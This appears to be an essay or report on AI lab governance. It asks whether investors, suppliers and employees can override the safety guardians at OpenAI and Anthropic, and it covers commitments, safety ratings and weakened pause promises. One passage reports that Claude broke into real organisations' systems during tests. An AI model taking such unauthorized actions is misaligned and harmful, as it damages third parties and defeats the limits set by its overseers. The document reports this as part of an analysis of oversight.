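Weiss thinks that only "fundamentalists", who would reduce risk no matter the consequences, could resist the pressure completely, and that they would harm society by rejecting useful products. A law against releasing the product without the safety feature would do some of the same harm, because the lab would close if the investor's threat was sincere. But investors would have little reason to threaten a guardian who could not legally give in.

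### Staff and suppliers who own shares

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic may have guarded against the wrong people. Hart and Zingales expected amoral drift to begin with the scattered shareholders of public companies. Both labs were private at the time and had no such shareholders, but they did have employees and suppliers with large stakes, whom the chapter calls "superstakeholders". These superstakeholders want profit as much as other shareholders do, and they can also cripple a lab by leaving. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would practically stop if Microsoft cut off access to its servers.

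Employees and suppliers who own shares in a lab have more reason to want it to take risks, because they profit if it succeeds. An employee with only a salary, or a supplier waiting for payment, mainly needs the lab to stay in business, since they would suffer if a gamble failed and gain little if it succeeded. By this reasoning, Broadcom, which leases chips to Anthropic, should prefer caution more than Amazon does, because Broadcom bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock but has agreed to lend the company up to $42 billion. However, Broadcom also wants to lease more chips, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the loan creates potential conflicts of interest, as Dina (2026) reports in *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*.

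The chapter's main evidence is the attempt to dismiss Altman, but its account of what happened is, by its own admission, speculative. It also understates the influence of ordinary investors. Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm that supplied neither labour nor computing power, led the 2024 funding round whose terms required OpenAI to remove its profit caps. OpenAI removed them a year later.

As one remedy, it considers paying employees more shares if the lab meets safety goals. But somebody would have to measure safety, and a typical three-year bonus period is too short for harms that might take a decade to appear. A lab could instead pay staff and suppliers in cash borrowed from people who care about its mission. The lenders might forgive the loan if the lab met its social goals, or the debt might turn into shares if the lab abandoned them.

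The chapter's main objection is that a private startup cannot find enough such lenders. This is less of a problem for Anthropic now that it can sell bonds to the public. Even so, a loan that a successful lab never has to repay is close to charity, and donors cannot supply the sums labs now need.

### What the labs owe

Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments, mostly for computing, had reached $900.9 billion by November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $70.7 billion of this falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Some of the total is avoidable. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of a slightly earlier total was conditional or could be cancelled.

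OpenAI publishes less. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion in signed contracts, including maximum amounts that OpenAI may never spend. About three-quarters of the total is with Oracle and Microsoft, and most of the contracts have no published cancellation terms. Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026) reports that a company presentation from July projected $856 billion of spending on computing and infrastructure by 2030. The presentation also projected that, between 2026 and 2030, OpenAI would spend $278 billion more cash than it took in.

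OpenAI will therefore have to keep asking investors for money, which puts its guardians in a position like the one Weiss describes. Anthropic's guardians are safer for now. The company expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, enough to cover the commitments due within a year with $46 billion left over. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion. If the trust's directors delayed a model for three months and this cost Anthropic a fifth of its revenue over that period, the loss would be about $3.4 billion, or 3 percent of the money it had just raised. Nobody could therefore credibly tell the directors that the delay would ruin the company.

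A slowdown lasting years could ruin Anthropic. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, its commitments average about $117 billion a year, as much as the whole offering raised. Amodei has said the company plans for growth near the bottom tenth of the range it considers possible. That leaves some margin if growth falls short, but a long pause would use it up.

### Bills and conditional loans

Suppliers can exert much of this pressure without making a threat. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports the minimum amounts that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses their computers. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic can end these contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them and does not fix the breach. Several suppliers have also promised Anthropic more money if it meets certain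 conditions.

| Supplier | What Anthropic has agreed to pay | Further money on offer after the share sales | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | Up to $10 billion | Anthropic meets revenue targets |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | Up to $15 billion | Computing capacity reaches set milestones |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | None reported | |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | None reported | |
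| Broadcom | Rent for chips | Up to $42 billion | Anthropic uses it only for that rent |
| AMD | Payments for chips | Up to $2.5 billion | AMD's chips reach delivery and deployment milestones |

Google can postpone its funding if Anthropic misses the revenue targets, so delaying a model could cost Anthropic money even if Google makes no demands. Anthropic says it has exceeded the targets so far. Rijo found that the company had blacked out the figures in the published contracts, along with Amazon's milestones, so outsiders cannot work out how long a delay would have to last before it affected the funding.

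Broadcom's loans carry 9 percent interest, or 13 percent if Anthropic borrows during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". On the full $42 billion, the higher rate would add about $1.7 billion a year in interest.

SpaceX has the clearest right to withdraw something Anthropic needs. Its contracts cover about $3.1 billion of computing capacity a month once everything is running, and either company can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. Musk controls SpaceX, which also develops rival models. He could then lawfully cancel for any reason, such as disliking a decision by Anthropic's directors. Anthropic would keep its other suppliers, but it might struggle to replace so much capacity in three months.

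### What Microsoft's contracts with OpenAI allowed

Microsoft has had more opportunity than any other supplier to use such power. Along with its licence to sell OpenAI's technology, Microsoft had a 2019 agreement that limited OpenAI's ability to raise capital, Fortune reports. OpenAI also ran largely on Microsoft's computers. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors calculate from one set of OpenAI's accounts that about 81 percent of OpenAI's spending on serving customers went to Microsoft.

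The limit on raising capital gave Microsoft bargaining power when OpenAI wanted to restructure, and the plan took nearly a year to negotiate. In October 2025 Microsoft lifted the limit and gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing. The deal left Microsoft with 27 percent of the company, access to OpenAI's models until 2032, even after AGI, and a commitment from OpenAI to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services. Microsoft can also use OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until an expert panel verifies that OpenAI has reached AGI, whichever comes first.

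OpenAI soon tested how much it could do without Microsoft's approval. Amazon promised it an investment of as much as $50 billion in February 2026, and OpenAI raised its spending commitment for Amazon's cloud services from $38 billion to $138 billion. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action. In an April memo quoted by index.vn, OpenAI's chief revenue officer complained that the Microsoft partnership "limits enterprise reach".

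Later that month the two companies changed their contract again. OpenAI can now sell all its products through any cloud company, and Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI still pays Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue, but total payments are capped and end in 2030, according to Quartz (2026). The payments no longer depend on whether OpenAI has reached AGI.

Microsoft used its power to get money and commercial rights. In 2023 it also used that power to influence OpenAI's leadership, when it offered jobs to the whole staff and Nadella objected to a possible director. None of these episodes involved a demand that OpenAI skip a safety test, so they do not show that Microsoft would have insisted on a dangerous release. Its power shrank as OpenAI found other suppliers, which now include smaller companies such as TensorWave. Dina (2026) reports in *TensorWave OpenAI deal* that TensorWave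 will provide 457 megawatts of computing capacity over six years.

### Why suppliers may hold back

The largest suppliers need the labs too. In AIStockWire's tally, all of Oracle's roughly $300 billion comes from OpenAI. On October 8, 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's revenue was well below a figure circulating among investors. Oracle's shares fell 6 percent that day and those of CoreWeave, another cloud company, fell 8 percent, according to *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The timing does not prove that the report caused the falls, but a supplier whose share price may depend on OpenAI's prospects would be unwise to cripple the company.

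Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth roughly $200 billion at the offer price. If Amazon stopped supplying Anthropic, it would damage that investment and could lose the right to at least $110 billion in payments. But a supplier with so much money in a lab also wants the lab to grow quickly. Its stake therefore protects the lab from being abandoned suddenly but does little to make it more cautious.

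Labs have also refused powerful partners and survived. OpenAI signed with Amazon despite Microsoft's objections. Anthropic rejected the Department of War's terms, and in June the department announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other companies' models (Fortune, 2026). Five months later, Anthropic completed its public offering.

OpenAI's slowdown in August and September 2026 is a closer test, because it involved safety. In early November the company reportedly raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). A few weeks of caution evidently did not drive investors away. But OpenAI's managers supported the slowdown, so investors did not have to choose between the managers and the guardians.

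Labour is harder to secure than money or computers. A lab can raise cash years before it needs it and sign long contracts for computing power. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centres. But employees can resign at any time, and California law voids most agreements that would stop them from joining a competitor. Unvested shares give them a reason to stay, and Anthropic's 5,300 people would find it harder to organise than OpenAI's 770 did. They would also need somewhere to go with enough computers to continue their work. Still, employees are probably the group most able to overrule the guardians of a lab that has plenty of cash and several suppliers of computing power.

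### Which powers are hardest to override

A claim on profit is the easiest formal right to lose, because each time a lab needs money, new investors can ask whoever holds the claim to give up part of it. OpenAI's nonprofit, for example, accepted shares in exchange for its claim to profits above the caps on investors' returns.

The right to appoint directors is more durable. Suppliers without votes cannot take it away. OpenAI's nonprofit kept it even though some investors could have reclaimed their money, but needed help from two attorneys general. The right does not guarantee that the directors will stay in office. Most of those who dismissed Altman gave up their seats under pressure, although no shareholder had the legal power to remove them.

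A veto over releases is probably the hardest power to override, at least for short delays. Employees keep their jobs, shares and chief executive, and suppliers still get paid, so neither group has much reason to resist. This fits Kolter's testimony that nobody resisted when OpenAI's safety committee asked for delays. But the veto weakens as the delay grows, because the lab loses revenue while it still has bills to pay. If guardians permanently blocked a lab's most valuable model, employees and suppliers might resist as strongly as they did when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman.

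OpenAI's Foundation is therefore better equipped for everyday caution than Anthropic's trust, which has no known veto and must work through the directors it elects. But Anthropic's cash lets those directors hold out longer.

### What would settle the dispute

A long period without conflict would not show who is right, since the guardians might have had no reason to refuse anything, or might have kept quiet because they expected to lose. The best test would be a case where guardians blocked a valuable model for six months or more against the chief executive's wishes. If Weiss is right, a supplier would hold back money or computing power, or employees would threaten to leave, until the guardians gave in. If the decision stood and the lab kept its staff and suppliers, formal control would look much stronger. The result might depend on how much cash the lab had, so one case would not settle the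 question for every lab.

Disclosure could help before such a crisis. OpenAI could say whether any investor or supplier objected when its safety committee delayed a model. Anthropic could publish Google's revenue targets and Amazon's milestones. Records of what guardians considered and then dropped would be even more valuable, because a threat may succeed without any public refusal. Labs are unlikely to volunteer these records, but lawsuits can force their release. The public learned of Nadella's messages about OpenAI's directors only because Musk sued the company.

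## Whether labs act differently according to who controls them

Keeping mission guardians in office helps outsiders only if the lab then behaves better. If control rights affect behaviour, labs with guardians should give up more profit for safety than labs controlled by investors or founders.

Law professors Moran Ofir and Ronit Levine-Schnur expect that who controls a lab makes little difference to how it acts. In *Why the Organizational Form of Corporations Matters for AI Governance*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they argue that a lab combining a nonprofit with a profit-making business gets the weaknesses of both. Its public-interest directors lack the money and backing to enforce the mission, and its shareholders cannot discipline the business. In their view, OpenAI's nonprofit improves the company's reputation but barely restrains it.

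A lab's behavior may also depend more on the people who run it than on the people who could remove them. Anthropic's founders worry about the risks of AI, and might have been just as careful without a trust. If so, founder-controlled labs should differ from one another as widely as their founders do.

### Ratings by outside experts

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from AI, grades AI companies twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3 from public documents, news reports and a questionnaire. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in six areas, deciding how much weight to give each of 37 indicators. The overall score is an average on a scale where a C is worth 2 and a B is worth 3.

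| Lab | Who controlled it in June 2026 | Overall score | Average without the governance grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A trust entitled to elect most directors | 2.66 (C+) | 2.5 |
| OpenAI | A nonprofit that appoints the board | 2.28 (C) | 2.1 |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, whose founders have extra votes | 2.01 (C) | 2.0 |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | 1.32 (D+) | 1.0 |
| xAI | Elon Musk, through SpaceX | 0.65 (F) | 0.5 |

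The two labs with guardians came first and second. But a company's governance grade is higher partly if its legal structure puts safety first, which makes the comparison partly circular. The last column leaves that grade out and uses the other published letter grades. The institute rounds these down, so the gaps between labs mean more than the figures themselves.

Without the governance grade, OpenAI is barely ahead of Google DeepMind, which has no guardians. The three labs controlled by founders with extra votes range from 0.5 to 2.0, a much wider spread than the gap between Google DeepMind and Anthropic. This fits the idea that founders matter more than structures. The table cannot show whether guardians do better than ordinary investors, because ordinary investors control none of the five labs.

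Guardians should make the most difference to extreme risks, which Anthropic's trust was designed to address. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI both got a D+ for their plans to keep far more capable AI under control. Google DeepMind got a D, and Meta and xAI each got an F.

The ratings can also change a lot while control stays the same. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI came fourth and Meta sixth in the previous edition. Six months later Meta was fourth and xAI seventh, although Zuckerberg and Musk had been in charge throughout. Meta had published a fuller safety plan and run more tests. Reviewers criticised xAI over reports that its chatbot, Grok, had produced sexual images of children, and for the first time the company did not answer the questionnaire.

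### What the grades leave out

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Their views could make the grades harsh for every lab, but do not obviously favour labs with guardians. The French company Mistral, which came last, complained that the method penalises companies that let customers download their models and add their own safeguards.

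A bigger problem is that the experts mostly saw what companies chose to disclose. For whistleblowing policies, the institute gave Anthropic 5.7 out of 10, Google 5.6 and OpenAI 5.4, so guardians made no visible difference. But Google had not published its policy and got much of its credit by describing it in the questionnaire. The institute gave no points where it had no information, so a company with an equally good policy that ignored the questionnaire could have scored far lower.

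Tests of the models themselves depend less on disclosure. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that a tracker launched in December 2026 found large differences in how safely leading models behave when they act on their own, and that downloadable models did worst. A lab's decision to let people download its models may therefore affect safety regardless of who controls the lab.

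### Promises to pause

Safety frameworks are labs' plans for testing for dangerous abilities and responding if they find them. In earlier versions of its framework, Anthropic promised to delay a model until the right protections were ready, whatever other labs did. It withdrew that promise in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* now separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

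The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), commits the company to delays in two situations involving "highly capable" models, such as one that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make that case, and Anthropic will wait until its own precautions are at least as good. It does not commit to waiting if a careless rival is close behind, although it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

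In a statement published by the Future of Life Institute, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who helped grade the companies, says they now plan to release systems even when it is "demonstrably unsafe to do so". Anthropic's policy is not quite that permissive, because the company must still explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. But the old promise would have bound Anthropic in a close race, when outsiders most need protection.

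The reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their promises too. OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if competitors are less careful, and Google DeepMind has in effect dropped its commitments to pause. xAI had no procedure connecting worrying test results to decisions about release.

Anthropic's guardians therefore did not prevent a retreat that also happened at labs without guardians. Anthropic's board has to consult the trust before it changes the policy, so the trustees had a chance to object. The policy's list of past changes does not record their advice. The board may have ignored them, or they may have sincerely agreed that pausing alone would do little good. The directors they had elected were not yet a majority of the board.

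### Tests, accidents and restricted releases

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+ for how they assess risks. Reviewers thought OpenAI tested for the widest range of dangers, but its outside testers finished only after many of its staff had started using the model. None of the labs ran controlled trials to measure how much its flagship model would help someone cause serious harm. Meta got a D+ and xAI a D−.

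Both labs with guardians had serious accidents in 2026. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. *Who Can Say No?* reports that it found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company then paused some higher-risk training for several weeks and agreed to an independent review by METR, a testing organisation.

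Anthropic deserves credit for searching its records and publishing what it found, but its openness makes labs harder to compare, because a lab that never searched would have nothing to report and might look safer.

Labs also restricted several powerful models. Anthropic judged Mythos, which found thousands of unknown software flaws, too dangerous for an unrestricted release. In June 2026 it publicly released Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered it to suspend access. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the government asked it to. Restrictions that the government ordered or requested reveal little about the guardians at either lab.

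Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, while Google accepted similar ones. This is the clearest case of a lab giving up money on principle. Supporters of guardians would predict this difference, but Amodei led the refusal, and Anthropic's managers might have refused even without a trust.

### Decisions by the guardians themselves

Few publicly known decisions clearly came from a guardian. The best evidence of one is Kolter's testimony that OpenAI's safety committee twice formally asked for a delay, but managers might have waited without being asked.

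Anthropic's trustees are best known for choosing directors, but they have also gained powers over safety reviews. From April 29, the trust could request an outside review of the company's risk reports, and the reviewers needed its approval (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic also promised to brief the trustees regularly. The change came 15 days after directors chosen by the trust became a majority of the board. The timing suggests that the majority may have contributed to the change, but Anthropic could have planned it earlier.

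Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, normally decide whether a model is safe enough and tell the board and the trust afterwards. But if a decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that rivals' models already create, the board and the trust must both approve the risk report.

This gives the trust a veto in one important case, but the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, so an employee may decide whether the exception applies. The board can also change the policy after only consulting the trust, so the trustees would have to rely on their directors to keep the veto. Still, if Anthropic published a report that needed the trust's approval, outsiders could trace a decision directly to the trustees.

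### Why the comparison proves little

Chance could easily explain the ranking. If the experts had ranked the five labs at random, the two with guardians would have taken the top two places one time in ten. For all nine companies in the index, the chance is one in 36, but the other four, three Chinese and one French, work under different laws.

A more serious problem is that founders chose these structures. People who worry about AI are more likely both to set up a trust and to test their models carefully, so Anthropic's high score could reflect its founders' beliefs even if the trust has never changed a decision. Similarly, Musk's control of xAI could explain both its poor score and its decision to give up benefit corporation status.

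Other pressures make the labs more alike. A lab may publish a safety framework only because California law requires it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. If all of them comply, their compliance will not show which labs wanted auditors. Labs also watch one another's release dates, and a guardian who would prefer to wait may agree to a launch because a rival has just announced one.

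### One careful lab among several

The people who control a lab may make it much safer without making the world much safer. Anthropic used this argument to justify weakening its promise to pause. It argued that if one lab stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the lab that stopped can no longer do safety research at the frontier. According to Fudan University's summary, Anthropic proposed instead that leading labs in several countries, including the United States and China, pause together, with a way to verify that all of them have stopped.

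Suppose five labs each cause an average of one serious accident per century, so that there are five in total. These figures are invented.

| What happens | Accidents per century |
|---|---|
| No lab changes | 5.0 |
| One lab halves its own accidents | 4.5 |
| The same, but its four rivals take some of its business and each cause 10 percent more | 4.9 |
| One lab halves its accidents and two rivals copy it | 3.5 |

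A careful lab achieves very little if its customers move to its rivals. But if two rivals copy its precautions, together they prevent twice as many accidents as it does alone. A guardian who wants to protect outsiders should therefore care a great deal whether other labs will adopt a precaution, and cheap precautions are the easiest to copy.

Labs copy one another. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. Meta and xAI now have frameworks too, and some of the practice has become law. *Who Can Say No?* reports that in September 2026 Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic, similar to what its employees have, and that Altman committed OpenAI to the same step. These examples are good evidence that one lab can influence others, but they do not show that guardians were responsible, because a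 chief executive took the public initiative in the second case.

Bad practices can spread between labs in the same way. One of the index's reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". If so, Anthropic's promise mattered to outsiders for more than the risks of its own models, and the trustees had more reason to defend it.

The argument from competition is also convenient for every lab, because each can say that its own caution would achieve nothing. If all of them act on this, none slows down. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of a joint pause, and Demis Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive, said he would support one. But the institute found that no company had promised to move first, and that the proposals did not define what would start or end a pause. The argument is most convincing against long pauses by a single lab,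 and is a poor excuse for skipping precautions that take little time or money, such as reporting accidents or letting outsiders check the tests.

### Evidence that would show more

Labs could publish how their boards, trusts and committees make safety decisions. *Who Can Say No?* proposes that labs name the person responsible for each major decision and count how many decisions changed after someone challenged them. It also asks them to show that somebody has used or tested the power to stop a system, or to admit that nobody has. These records would distinguish the influence of these bodies from managers' own caution, provided that labs included the embarrassing cases.

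Studying a change of control at one lab would also help, particularly if researchers could compare that lab with one whose control stayed the same, much as the German study compared companies founded before and after a change in the law. Anthropic's public offering is one opportunity, since its founders have had far more power over the trust since November 2026. Researchers could check whether Anthropic changed how it delays models, reports accidents and revises its policy, and whether OpenAI changed in the same way. The offering also brought in new shareholders and a great deal of money, so the cause of any difference would still be in some doubt.

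A costly choice on which a lab's guardians and managers openly disagreed would show much more clearly whether control affects what the lab does. OpenAI may already have faced such a choice, if its managers wanted to release the models that Kolter's committee delayed.
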